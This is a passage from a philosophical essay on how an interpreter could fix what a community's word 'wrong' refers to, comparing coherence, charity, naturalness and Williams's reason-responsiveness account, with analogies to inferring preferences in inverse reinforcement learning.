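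Suppose that she first condemned the comforting lie, then withdrew the condemnation when she learned how much happiness it had brought. On the U reading, she corrected a factual mistake. On the K reading, she was right the first time and let an irrelevant fact change her mind. The L reading has more difficulty explaining the change, because an infallible speaker has nothing to retract and no act can be both on and off the same list. The interpreter can repair it by saying that the list changed and that "I was mistaken" is one more habit of speech. Or he can put only her final verdicts on the list and give up the claim that she is infallible before she reaches them. Both repairs are awkward, but he has no premise yet that rules them out.

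Her explanations seem to be better evidence. If she says that beating a servant is wrong because it makes him miserable, she appears to be telling us that "wrong" refers to U. To use this evidence, the interpreter must already know what she means by "because" and "miserable". Even if he does, he may have learned only what she believes about wrongness. Williams describes Sally, who considers many actual and possible cases, argues them through with people she trusts, and concludes that to be wrong is to fail to maximise pleasure. If wrongness is K, Sally has made a reasonable mistake, and she would still explain her verdicts in terms of pleasure.

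He could also ask her which of her own verdicts were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this method for preferences, because people's assessments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and people don't see all of their own biases. If a speaker in Utilitas called a verdict a mistake when we asked about killing first, but defended it when we asked about lying first, we would have to decide which answer to trust.

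### Reading blame as approval

Blame seems to be the evidence most likely to rule out the mirror image. If "wrong" means "permissible", the speaker blames the robber because she thinks he acted permissibly, and spares the rescuer blame because she thinks the rescuer acted impermissibly. People often blame others unfairly, but usually because they have misjudged what someone did or why. The speaker has not made that kind of mistake, and it is hard to see how her blame could make sense. So the interpreter seems entitled to reject this reading.

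But he is relying on his knowledge that she feels blame towards the robber. He observes only a scowl, a raised voice and perhaps a shove. If he may reverse the meaning of her word, he may also try reversing the feeling and calling it approval. On this reading, she approves of the robber because she thinks he did something permissible, and withholds approval from the rescuer because she thinks he did not, so her feelings again make sense given her judgements.

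Philosophers of language know this kind of compensation well. *Radical parochialism about reference* (Gamester and Williams, 2021) illustrates it by swapping Boris Johnson with a toothbrush. Under the swapped interpretation, the name "Boris Johnson" refers to the toothbrush, and "is a Tory" is true of anything whose counterpart under the swap is a Tory. The toothbrush's counterpart is Johnson, so "Boris Johnson is a Tory" is true in the same circumstances as before. In the moral case, the compensation only partly works. Reversing "wrong" changes what her sentences say and makes her mistaken about most of the ten acts. Reversing blame as well makes sense of her reactions again, but it undoes neither change.

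Sud finds a related problem with a popular remedy for indeterminacy, the view that words tend to refer to natural properties (those that match real divisions in the world). He argues that if this view covers predicates such as "dog" but not logical words such as "something", the reference of both becomes radically indeterminate again, given an assumption about the limits of our language. Similarly, a rule about which judgements should lead to blame does little to fix what "wrong" refers to if the meaning of "blame" can change too.

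Deliberation is harder to reverse. The speaker who calls robbery wrong also refrains from robbing people. If "wrong" means "permissible", she avoids robbery because she thinks it is permissible. The interpreter could call her avoidance a kind of pursuit, but she still robs no one, so he would have to misdescribe what she does as well as what she thinks. How far he can take the reversal depends on whether he may reinterpret her actions.

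### What it buys to take action and experience as given

Lewis's interpreter starts from the physical facts and, as Elliott stresses in *Radical Misinterpretation*, has no facts about what anyone thinks, means or wants, so he would have to work out even what the agent is doing. Williams instead takes as given what the agent does and experiences, and looks for the beliefs and desires that best account for her dispositions to act in the light of her experience. He acknowledges that this explains all mental representation only if someone supplies a separate theory of action and experience. Chalmers notes that Williams elsewhere combines his approach to thought with a teleological theory of perception, which is a candidate for the perceptual part. On such theories, a brain cell represents edges because its firing went together with edges in the environment where it evolved.

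Armstrong and Mindermann also start with interpreted actions, since a policy specifies that the woman takes the cake, not merely that her arm moves. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* takes experience as fixed instead, and builds all other content out of sense data that refer to their own occurrence.

If we fix what the speaker does and experiences, the interpreter can't reverse everything at once. Suppose we know that she sees the robber climb out of her neighbour's window with a purse, then bolts her door against him and refuses to sell him bread. The interpreter can still say that she approves of him, by adding that she wants to please him and believes that robbers enjoy being hungry and locked out. Her actions then follow from her beliefs and desires, so standards of coherence alone don't rule this out. The rival interpretations still fit, but the strangeness has moved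 from her word and her feelings to her beliefs about robbers.

Williams makes the same point about coherence in general. Someone whose initial beliefs are wild enough can coherently conclude, after ordinary experiences, that the world will explode tomorrow. To reject the story about robbers, we have to say that nothing in the speaker's experience gives her a good reason to believe it. That is a claim about what she ought to believe, which the given facts about her actions and experiences do not include.

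Williams's argument treats blame as an emotion we can already recognise, although he does not list it among the things given. He presupposes that blame, strictly speaking, has a special link to moral wrongness, and that we are speaking loosely when we say we "blame" ourselves for an unwise but innocent choice. An interpreter who recognises blame only by this link is reasoning in a circle, because he wants to use blame to find out which of her thoughts concern wrongness, but he must know that her feeling concerns wrongness before he can call it blame.

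He can avoid the circle by identifying blame through action and experience, for example by how it feels, the hostility it produces, and how it fades after an apology. He would then interpret her actions and experiences first, blame second and "wrong" last. This order seems workable, but anger at a clumsy waiter may look and feel much the same as blame. Williams accepts that anyone who denies his presupposition has more work to do to isolate the moral cases.

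The poker player from the previous section raises the same difficulty, because we can read her motive from the program inside her only if we know what its variables stand for. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, if she plays for money, she calls rather than folds when her estimated chance of winning is above one half. If she plays to please her opponent, she calls when it is below one half. An interpreter who mistook this variable for her chance of losing would therefore mistake one motive for the other.

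The label "blame" matters in the same way for the speaker in Utilitas. Once the interpreter has applied it to the feeling that follows her judgements, he can't make sense of her by reading "wrong" as "permissible". Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could tell what a human player wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew her opponent's hand. But they also say that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour. A neighbour who sees the speaker scowl at the robber and recognises blame has probably made some of these assumptions too.

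## Trying tie-breakers that carry no moral content

Perhaps the interpreter doesn't need the neighbour's assumptions. He could choose between interpretations without claiming anything about which acts are wrong, by preferring those on which the speaker's attitudes are coherent, most of her judgements are true, or her words refer to natural properties. If these preferences, alone or together, left only one referent for "wrong", the gap between goals and errors would not return when we interpret that word.

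### Coherence and the bubble puzzle

Williams describes a Bayesian way of preferring coherence. An interpretation gives the agent a probability for each proposition, which measures how strongly she believes it, and a utility, which measures how much she wants it to be true. The correct interpretation is the one that comes closest to meeting four requirements:

- Her probabilities obey the laws of probability.
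- She updates them by conditionalising. After learning E, she believes H as strongly as she previously believed H on the supposition that E.
- Her desires for means fit her desires for ends, in the way that a formal theory of decision lays down.
- Of the things she thinks she can do, she does the one she most wants to do.

The citizen of Utilitas can meet all four whether "wrong" refers to U, failing to maximise pleasure, or K, violating the categorical imperative. Suppose it refers to K, and she began 95% confident that any act which fails to maximise pleasure violates the categorical imperative. When she learns that keeping a certain promise will fail to maximise pleasure, she becomes 95% confident that keeping it violates the categorical imperative, so she calls it wrong. Her starting opinion is odd but coherent, as was the story about robbers who enjoy being hungry. If we replace "violates"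 with "complies with", we get an equally coherent version of the not-K reading.

Coherence also fails to settle what people believe and want about ordinary matters. Lewis sketched an argument for this in 1983, and *Representational Scepticism* (Williams, 2016) develops it into the "bubble puzzle". Karl sees a pile of banknotes beyond his reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. On the sensible interpretation, he believes that he lives in a normal world, and he would rather be rich in it than poor. On the deviant interpretation, he believes that things behave in the usual way only inside a bubble extending a few hundred miles around him. He would rather be rich than poor in a world like that, and he doesn't care what happens in normal worlds, because he is almost certain that he isn't in one. Either set of attitudes explains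 why he hits the seesaw.

We can repeat this construction for everything Karl does. Each normal world has a counterpart that matches it inside the bubble but behaves erratically outside. The deviant interpretation swaps his attitudes to the two. If the bubble contains everything he perceives and does, the swap makes no difference to his choices. The same construction would let us interpret the citizen of Utilitas as indifferent to wells that strangers poison a thousand miles away, however angrily she condemns the poisoners when she reads about them.

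In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) uses a numerical example to compare two interpretations of an agent. The example has three possible worlds that match in everything the agent ever perceives or does.

| World | Probability, sensible | Utility, sensible | Probability, twisted | Utility, twisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
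| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On both interpretations, the three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average utility of 7. He can't learn from experience which of the three he is in, and he can't act to select one, so only the total and the average affect his choices. But on the sensible interpretation he thinks the third world is the most likely of the three and wants it most, while on the twisted one he rules it out and wants it least.

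The puzzle depends on a theory of practical rationality. Williams shows that Lewis's sketch works on one such theory but fails on the rival that Lewis accepted, though Williams also suggests ways to generalise it. Where the puzzle arises, it is in one respect worse for the interpreter than the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary, whereas the two interpretations of Karl share an ideally coherent planner. They can still assign him different desires because they also assign him different beliefs to compensate. Methods that recover a reward function by watching an agent in several environments avoid this problem only because they assume that the agent knows how each environment works.

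According to Elliott, Lewis's remedy was to add a principle of charity, which favours reasonable attitudes. That would rule out the bubble, since nothing in Karl's life gives him reason to believe in it. But that judgement is about what Karl ought to believe, so the interpreter would no longer be relying on coherence alone.

### Why representation theorems do not help

Representation theorems in decision theory seem to make such a remedy unnecessary, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that no existing theorem lets an interpreter work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility, and some theorems add that only one assignment of probabilities and utilities will do. If an interpreter could read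 a person's preferences off her choices, he could then calculate her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that each theorem leaves the answer open, does not apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter cannot have.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which both Lewis and Davidson used, leaves the answer open. If we give a trivially true proposition a utility of zero, Jeffrey's axioms fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Suppose Karla hopes that her career will succeed and, mildly, that it will snow. Her preferences could come from giving success a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 10, and snow a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 3. They could also come from giving success 0.4 and 15, and snow 0.45 and 3.33. The products are 6 for success and about 1.5 for snow either way, so her preferences don't settle whether she thinks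 success is likelier than snow. Xing's result about noisy choosers had the same form.

The ambiguity disappears if there is no limit to how much Karla can want things, so that for every prospect there is a better one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like this, and find it even less plausible that having beliefs should depend on having such desires.

Leonard Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of scale. But it requires the agent to have an extraordinary range of preferences. For every possible consequence, she must rank an act that would produce it whatever the world was like. Gaifman and Liu later reduced the number of these acts to two, but even two are hard to find. Suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She must then rank an act that would have the same consequence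 whether the meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No sensible person thinks she could perform such an act. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs and desires is a matter of satisfying the axioms, which would imply that ordinary people have neither.

James Joyce and Richard Bradley remove Jeffrey's ambiguity in other ways, but both need information that the interpreter lacks. Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them, which nobody can derive from her preferences. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer." We can watch her choose chicken and white wine over beef and beer, but no choice of dinner would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

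Davidson's interpreter could instead show her the two sentences and ask which she would rather have true, but he would then have to know which of her words means "if". Davidson had a method for identifying a word for "not both" from choices and defining other connectives from it. That method works only for connectives that form sentences whose truth depends solely on the truth of their parts, and Bradley's conditional is not such a connective.

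Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to expect a better theorem, though they don't claim one is impossible. Its axioms would have to be weak enough for every ordinary person to satisfy and strong enough to single out her beliefs. Elliott is no more hopeful. He argues that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires, and that the theorems seem to show otherwise only because they represent choices in a problematic way. Most of the propositions a person can think about are ones she can't make true.

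An interpreter who already knows what the speaker does and experiences has some of the information that the interpreter in the trilemma lacks. But he still faces the bubble puzzle, because Williams gives the interpreter this knowledge from the start.

### Assuming that most of her judgements are true

Davidson's interpreter, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe him, chooses meanings that make true as many as possible of the sentences a speaker holds true. To apply a version of this rule to the ten acts of the previous section, we assume that each of the speaker's verdicts has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The table gives the probability of her ten verdicts if "wrong" refers to each candidate, including L, the list of acts she condemns. The last column gives the probability if each verdict has only a 10% chance of being correct.

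| Referent | Verdicts matched | If she is 90% reliable | If she is 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 0.35 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| L | 10 | 0.35 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| K | 7 | 0.0005 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| not-K | 3 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 |

The probability for U is 0.9¹⁰, and for K it is 0.9⁷ × 0.1³. Their ratio is 9³, or 729, a factor of nine for each act on which U and K differ. An interpreter who began with even odds would become almost certain that "wrong" does not refer to K.

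This is essentially the usual fix in inverse reinforcement learning. A noisy chooser takes the better of two options 90% of the time if the exponent times the gap in value is about 2.2. For a speaker who is 10% reliable, that product is about −2.2, so the exponent is negative, as it is for the anti-rational chooser. As the table shows, not-K at 10% reliability fits exactly as well as K at 90%. For the same reason, not-U at 10% would fit as well as U at 90%.

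The interpreter could try to infer her reliability from the evidence by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and averaging over them. Then U beats K by 120 to 1, but U ties with not-U, and K with not-K. To break these ties, he has to assume that she is right more often than wrong. He can't learn this by counting her mistakes, because he can't tell which verdicts are mistakes until he knows what "wrong" refers to. If the 90% is a bare statistic with no moral content, he has no support for it. If he defends it by saying that any competent moral thinker gets most cases right, he is making a claim about what it is to reason well.

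The ratio of 729 also depends on treating her errors as independent, which moral errors often are not. If "wrong" refers to K, her three mistakes all come from her belief in maximising pleasure. Suppose that on each reading there is a 10% chance that she holds the other community's moral theory, and that she applies whichever theory she holds with 90% accuracy. The odds in favour of U then drop from 729:1 to about 9:1. More verdicts of the same kind would barely change these odds, because one mistaken theory can explain a hundred such mistakes as easily as three.

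U and L match the same ten verdicts, so no amount of reliability separates them. Asking about more acts may even favour L. If she condemns an eleventh act that maximises pleasure, she has made one error under U and none under L, provided that the list is open-ended and includes whatever she condemns. The odds then favour L by nine to one. The more strongly an interpreter prefers to make her judgements true, the more he should prefer a property about which she cannot be mistaken, which is the "do what you did" reward again.

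The assumption causes a problem in Kantopia even without L. A Kantopian whose verdicts match K on all ten acts matches U on only seven, so the odds are 729 to 1 that his word refers to K. If he says that killing one innocent person to save many is wrong and the citizen of Utilitas denies it, the interpreter has to count both as correct, which means they don't disagree. Anyone who accepts the stability thesis must conclude that the interpreter has misread at least one of them.

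Davidson's rule is also hard to apply from scratch, since the interpreter has to know which sentences the speaker holds true before he can interpret them so that they come out true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Jeffrey's ambiguity also affects which sentences count as held true. If holding a sentence true means being more than 50% confident in it, Karla holds "my career will succeed" true on the interpretation that makes her 60% confident but not on the one that makes her 40% confident.

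### Preferring natural properties

Sud criticises reference magnetism, the view that words tend to refer to natural properties. In *Realism, Meta-semantics, and Risk*, Dunaway (2016) contrasts highly natural properties, such as mass and charge, with the property of being composed of his left little finger and the tip of the Eiffel Tower. If natural properties are easier to refer to, a community can refer to one even if it doesn't apply its word to exactly the right things.

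Dunaway supports this with pairs of communities that apply the same word to different things. One community applies "gold" only to the element, and the other also applies it to some pieces of fool's gold. When they argue about such a piece, they seem to disagree, and the second community seems to be mistaken. But if one community calls only lettuce dishes "salad" and the other includes couscous, they seem merely to use the word differently. Reference magnetism would explain the contrast, because being gold is a highly natural property and being made mainly of lettuce is not.

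Naturalness counts heavily against L, because the assorted acts that one woman condemns have little more in common than the finger and the tower, whether we list the acts or describe them as whatever she condemns. So the interpreter can combine two tie-breakers. The assumption of 90% reliability makes K and not-K very improbable, and naturalness counts against L, which leaves only U of the four candidates. This may satisfy someone who thinks that the citizens of Utilitas and Kantopia really are talking past each other. He must still explain where the 90% comes from, but he needs no view about which acts are wrong. The combination fails only for those who accept stability, since it assigns K to the Kantopians.

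Naturalness helps less to resolve the ambiguity in Karla's beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no clear sense in which one of the rival probability functions matches the divisions of reality better than another.

Dunaway and McPherson (2016) try to secure stability by giving naturalness more weight. As Williams explains it, their proposal trades off naturalness against fit with what people say, and the correct interpretation has the best overall score. Suppose again that Kant was right about morality. U fits the talk in Utilitas better, but Dunaway and McPherson argue that the greater naturalness of K, the Kantian property, outweighs the difference, so "wrong" refers to K in both communities.

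If we treat naturalness as a prior weight in the earlier calculation, K has to be more than 729 times as natural as U. A hundred acts in the same proportions would produce thirty disagreements, and the required factor would rise to about 4 × 10²⁸. If we traced all her errors to a single mistaken theory, the factor would stay near nine. Dunaway and McPherson need not accept this way of combining the scores, but any trade-off raises the question of how much misuse a natural property can outweigh.

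They also have to explain why a moral property should be natural at all. Lewis seems to have measured a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physical properties, and such a definition of the categorical imperative would be very long. Dunaway and McPherson propose instead that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and they count moral theory as one.

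Laura and François Schroeter (2013) had already raised a worry about proposals of this kind. If conventional morality, maximising preferences, maximising human flourishing and obeying the categorical imperative are all equally natural, naturalness cannot select one of them. Dunaway and McPherson can reply that not all of these properties are basic to a serious science. They need not grant, for instance, that conventional morality is basic to one.

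Williams nonetheless thinks that a worry of this kind is fatal, and illustrates it with a community of egoists. Their concept has the same role as ours, but they think that the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's own interests. Maximising self-interest plausibly has a basic place in economics, psychology or the theory of prudence, so it is as natural as any moral property. It also fits the egoists' verdicts better. Suppose that an egoist's ten verdicts all match the property of failing to maximise self-interest, and that five match K. The odds from fit are then 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of imprudence, and naturalness does nothing to offset them. So the egoists' word refers to imprudence, although it has the role that was supposed to guarantee reference to wrongness.

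The example would still work under a different account of naturalness, as long as at least one property of acts other than wrongness counted as maximally natural. We could then imagine people who mistake that property for wrongness. Williams finds it hard to think of an account that would count wrongness as maximally natural but exclude every other property of acts from the sciences and the rest of normative theory.

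The mirror image raises a smaller problem. Williams states Dunaway and McPherson's proposal in terms of permissibility, which on the Kantian assumption is not-K. Not-K is slightly more natural than K if moral theory treats permissibility as basic and defines wrongness as its absence, but K is slightly more natural if the theory starts from wrongness. In the cake example, which account was simpler likewise depended on whether we described the chooser's values or her costs. Fit with the ten verdicts favours K over not-K, but only if the speaker is right more often than wrong.

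### Two ways to defend naturalness

Dunaway's paper, from May 2016, predates Williams's published objection but suggests a reply to it. He holds that "ought" is only moderately stable, meaning that small differences in use do not change what it refers to but wholesale differences can. He imagines one community that uses "ought" for the best possible act and another that uses it for the best act a person could feasibly perform. He finds it natural to say that both use the word correctly, refer to different properties and do not disagree. A defender of naturalness could say the same about the egoists.

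In another of Dunaway's examples, Alice's community calls it obligatory to give away a tenth of her income, then gradually restricts "ought" to what typical people could do without great distress. After the change, the word refers to a new property, even when used by someone whose own usage has stayed the same. Dunaway adds that beliefs expressed with "ought" stay connected to motivation, blame and praise throughout. So he accepts that a concept can keep its role while its referent changes, which the stability thesis denies.

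The reply therefore saves the theory by giving up the full thesis Williams wants to explain. It also needs a reason for treating the egoists differently from Utilitas. Dunaway himself thinks that two communities disagree if one applies "ought" to whatever maximises happiness and the other refuses to when maximising happiness would infringe someone's autonomy. The egoists' usage is further from ours, but if they blamed a Kantopian for helping a stranger, he would surely think they were mistaken about something.

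Mark van Roojen (2006) offers a different defence, on which a property is natural relative to a discipline. The divisions that matter in physics may not matter in biology, and the easiest properties to refer to are those natural for the discipline one is engaged in. This seems to deal with the egoists, because they are moralising when they blame people, and wrongness is more natural than self-interest relative to moral theory, though self-interest may be basic to economics.

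The difficulty, which Williams credits to Schroeter and Schroeter, is that "engaged in moral theory" already describes what someone is thinking about. The interpreter would have to know that the egoists were discussing morality and not prudence before he could use naturalness to determine what their word refers to. He could try to identify moral discussion by its connection with blame, but he would then be relying partly on the word's role, where van Roojen relies on the discipline. Williams also makes magnetism relative, but to the role of a concept, and he derives the magnetism of natural properties from a claim about good inductive reasoning.

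### How this compares with the failure of simplicity

Naturalness and simplicity both break ties by ranking the candidates on features that don't depend on how well they fit the evidence. Simplicity fails to exclude the absurd hypothesis that the woman wants only to do what she does. Naturalness does exclude L, the corresponding absurd reading of "wrong", but it can't exclude every sensible-looking rival.

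The arguments against them also differ in strength. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their bound on simplicity for every policy, in any reasonable programming language. Williams describes one possible community, which is enough to refute a theory meant to guarantee stability. But his example leaves open whether naturalness gives the right result in Utilitas, where U might not be basic to any serious science. His argument also depends on the judgement that the egoists are talking about wrongness, and a philosopher who rejects that judgement can keep reference magnetism. The bound on simplicity doesn't depend on a judgement about cases.

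Both measures are incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann have no general account of which programming languages are reasonable, and Dunaway and McPherson need to say which sciences are serious. An interpreter could make "wrong" refer to K among the egoists by counting moral theory as serious and excluding economics, psychology and the theory of prudence. But unless he had an independent reason to draw the line there, he would be choosing his measure of naturalness to suit the referent he wanted.

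## How standards of good reasoning fix what "wrong" refers to

Williams's theory, substantive radical interpretation, uses normative claims. On this theory, the correct interpretation of a speaker is the one that makes her most rational, and being rational includes having thoughts and feelings she has good reason to have. Lewis had proposed something similar, but he gave only a few examples of what the standards for good reasons might be.

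A person's attitudes can be coherent however strange they are. Someone might want a saucer of mud for its own sake, or not care at all what happens to her on future Tuesdays, and still plan and choose impeccably. Williams thinks something is more deeply wrong with her than with a person who has an ordinary false belief, and that she lacks a good reason for her attitudes. He calls a person reason-responsive to the extent that she responds as she should to the reasons she has. An interpreter can therefore use theories of what people have reason to believe and do to work out which interpretation makes the speaker more reason-responsive. This already rules out the interpretation on which the citizen of Utilitas locks the robber out in order to please him.

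In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams supplies the account of perception and action that his paper takes for granted. His summary of the book, published under the same title (2021), compares perceptions to the states of a thermostat's sensor, each of which represents a range of temperatures because its function is to occur at those temperatures. Intentions to move get their content from what they have the function of producing. But a belief can be false even when everything is working properly. Someone may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, but the wall then falls down. For beliefs and desires, Williams therefore also relies on facts about which beliefs a person's evidence justifies and which actions her beliefs and desires justify.

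### Green and grue

Suppose a woman has searched carefully for emeralds and found 500, all of them green. She thinks of each one as "G" and concludes that all emeralds are G. Her concept might refer to green, or to grue, a property that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain time T, or blue and first observed after T. If T is still in the future, all 500 emeralds are both green and grue, so on either interpretation she has generalised from 500 cases.

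Coherence doesn't favour either interpretation. Whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, the ones she found before T were certain to be green, so Bayes's rule doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. A person who started out favouring grue would be as coherent as one who started out favouring green.

To break the tie, the interpreter has to assume that 500 green emeralds are a reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but no reason to believe that all are grue. If that is true, the woman is more reasonable when G is interpreted as green, so that interpretation is correct, other things being equal. But a subjective Bayesian, who thinks that all coherent starting opinions are equally reasonable, should deny that generalising with grue is any worse.

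Williams uses this argument to recover a modest version of reference magnetism. He adds the premise that the more natural a property is, the more reason we have to generalise from observed cases of it, and he admits that this is contentious. Given this premise, an interpretation makes a person more reasonable if it assigns natural properties to the concepts she uses in induction, so those concepts tend to refer to natural properties.

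The preference for natural referents applies only to concepts that a person uses to generalise. If she never generalises with a concept, an interpretation that gives it a natural referent is worse for doing so, because it implies that she is ignoring good evidence.

The preference also doesn't settle which of the serious candidates "wrong" refers to. People generalise about wrongness, for example when they expect a merchant who has cheated several customers to wrong the next one. But they could also reasonably generalise about violating the categorical imperative, failing to maximise pleasure or failing to serve one's own interests. Making sense of people's inductions may count against L, the assorted acts that one woman condemns, but it does not count against K, U or the egoists' property. The egoists therefore do not refute this version of magnetism, which was never meant to fix the referent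 of "wrong" on its own.

Even for colour words, the argument depends heavily on epistemology. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, discusses an objection from Imogen Dickie, who imagines that Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, when in fact a demon has been hitting them on a whim. The balls' colour explains nothing, so Dickie doubts that Sally is any more reasonable if her concept refers to red than if it refers to some bizarre substitute. Williams replies that Sally reasoned well from misleading data. He thinks an explanation can be good without being true, provided that it predicts the data, is simple, and uses properties of a kind that can explain things. He also has to hold that redness is such a property even in a world where it explains nothing. He defends this with a theory on which a method of forming beliefs must be reliable in normal worlds,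 and he counts the demon's world as abnormal.

### Sally and Harry

The argument about moral words replaces induction with blame. When Sally learns that Harry cheated in his exams, she judges that his cheating is W and blames him for it. She also learns that he voted tactically in an election, backing a candidate he did not much like to keep out a worse one, but she judges that this is not W and does not blame him. W therefore has the same role as in Utilitas and Kantopia, and Williams argues that it must refer to wrongness.

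On his theory, the correct interpretation makes Sally as reason-responsive as possible overall. An interpretation that makes good sense of her blame might make nonsense of something else in her mind and so lose on balance. Williams rules this out with a premise that he calls conceptual-role determinism:

To interpret Sally as most reason-responsive overall, we must take W to refer to something that makes the link between her W-judgements and blame most reason-responsive.

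This amounts to assuming that other things are equal, which lets the interpreter ignore everything Sally does with W except blame. Some philosophers think that every concept has a characteristic role which fixes its referent. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams says that he has no such general theory, and no recipe for concepts such as cat, game or carburettor. He asserts the premise concept by concept, and accepts that it fails for some unusual speakers.

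The rest of the argument consists of four normative premises about a reason-responsive person:

1. If she judged that Harry's cheating was wrong and that he had no excuse, this would make her blame him for it.
2. If she judged that his cheating had some feature that does not entail wrongness, and that he had no excuse, this would not make her blame him for it.
3. If she judged that his tactical voting was not wrong, this would stop her from blaming him for it.
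4. If she judged that his tactical voting lacked some feature that wrongness does not entail, this would not stop her from blaming him for it.

A feature entails wrongness if no act could have it without being wrong. Wrongness entails a feature if no act could be wrong without having it. Each premise also includes the qualifier "directly and indefeasibly", which matters when Sally has a moral theory of her own.

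Premises 1 and 3 imply that Sally's feelings make sense if W refers to wrongness. The other two premises rule out other properties that W might refer to. Premise 2 excludes properties that are too broad, such as being either wrong or foolish. Harry's cheating has this property, but so does lending money to a known gambler. A reasonable person does not blame someone merely because he did something either wrong or foolish, and would want to know which it was.

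Suppose that W referred to being deceptive in pursuit of one's own interests. If every such act is wrong, premise 2 allows this interpretation. But when Sally judged that the tactical voting was not W, she would have judged only that it was not self-serving deception. Harry might still have done wrong in some other way, so her judgement would not give her a good reason to withhold blame. Premise 4 therefore excludes this property because it is too narrow.

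Each premise rules out failing to maximise pleasure as what "wrong" refers to. On the working assumption that wrongness is K, some acts that fail to maximise pleasure are permissible, so judging that an act fails to maximise pleasure is not a good enough basis for blame. Some acts that maximise pleasure are also wrong on this assumption, so judging that an act maximises pleasure is not a good enough basis for withholding blame.

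The remaining property entails wrongness and is entailed by it, so it applies to exactly the wrong acts in every possible case. The four premises cannot distinguish wrongness from another property that necessarily applies to the same acts, but substituting one for the other would never change whether a verdict was true. Williams gets the full stability thesis by restating the premises to cover any act by anyone.

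### Why a convinced utilitarian still refers to wrongness

Suppose Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She judges that Harry's cheating produced less pleasure than he could have produced, and she blames him. This looks like a counterexample to premise 2, since a judgement about pleasure has led a thoughtful person to blame someone.

Premise 2 covers only judgements that lead directly to blame, so it does not apply to Sally's judgement about pleasure. She combines that judgement with her moral theory and infers that the cheating was wrong. Only this conclusion leads her directly to blame Harry.

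Williams considers Sally's utilitarianism reasonable, though mistaken, because she reached it through careful thought and discussion. Williams also considers her direct disposition to blame people she thinks have done wrong without excuse reasonable. Her habit of blaming people who fail to maximise pleasure follows from the theory and this disposition, so it is reasonable too.

If we reinterpret W as meaning "failing to maximise pleasure", Sally's moral theory becomes true. But she is now directly disposed to blame people for failing to maximise pleasure, which by assumption is not a good basis for blame. This interpretation makes her more accurate but less reasonable, and Williams's theory favours interpretations only for making her more reasonable. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) identifies this as the crucial difference between theories that maximise rationality and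 theories that maximise true belief. Dogramaci doubts, however, that many people reach their moral errors as responsibly as Sally did.

He also objects to the word "indefeasibly", which seems to mean that nothing else a person learned could reasonably break the link. He argues that all justification is defeasible, because someone could always have good grounds for trusting a guru who is mistaken. If Sally's guru told her that cheating in exams never deserves blame, even when it is wrong, she might reasonably stop blaming Harry.

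Dogramaci therefore leaves the word out and keeps "directly". This makes premises 1 and 3 easier to accept, since they no longer require an unbreakable link, but it makes premises 2 and 4 more demanding. With the word in place, premise 2 allows a reasonable person to go straight from "he deceived her" to blaming him, as long as the person would stop on learning that he was planning a surprise party. Without the word, premise 2 forbids even this tentative step, unless all deception is wrong.

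### A schema for any role and any moral theory

Nothing in the form of the argument depends on blame or on Kant. Let R be whatever role we think is distinctive of "wrong". The premises then take this general form:

- Judging an act wrong directly and indefeasibly leads a reason-responsive person to do what R requires.
- Judging that an act has a feature that does not entail wrongness does not lead her to do it in this way.
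- Judging an act not wrong directly and indefeasibly leads her to refrain.
- Judging that an act lacks a feature that wrongness does not entail does not lead her to refrain in this way.

For example, Ralph Wedgwood connects moral concepts with preference and deliberation more than with blame. On a version of his view, a reasonable person who judged that Harry's cheating was wrong would prefer him not to cheat. If the four premises are true of both blame and preference, one community could connect its moral words with blame and another with preference, and both could still refer to the same property.

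The conclusion in every case is that W refers to wrongness, whatever wrongness is. If the utilitarians are right and Kant was wrong, then by the same argument the Kantopians refer to U and are mistaken about killing one person to save many. The schema is valid under any of these substitutions, but the resulting argument is sound only if its premises are true.

The premises must also apply to every reason-responsive person, whatever she wants. Peter Railton and Richard Boyd think that moral reasons do depend on a person's aims, though on aims deeply rooted in human nature. Williams assumes that they are wrong, but he shows how to adapt the argument if they are right. We would restrict the premises to people who have a certain aim T, and conclude that "wrong" refers to the same property for all of them. Kantians and utilitarians could still disagree if both had this aim.

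### Whether wrongness is a reason for blame

The premises may seem to misdescribe why people blame each other. Sally's reason for blaming Harry is surely that he deceived his examiners, and Jonathan Dancy argues that adding the act's wrongness as a further reason counts the same reason twice. Other philosophers have suspected that a person has a kind of moral fetish if verdicts of wrongness move her more than deceit or cruelty do. Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" suggests another complaint, that a decent person doesn't need to classify deceit as wrong before resenting it.

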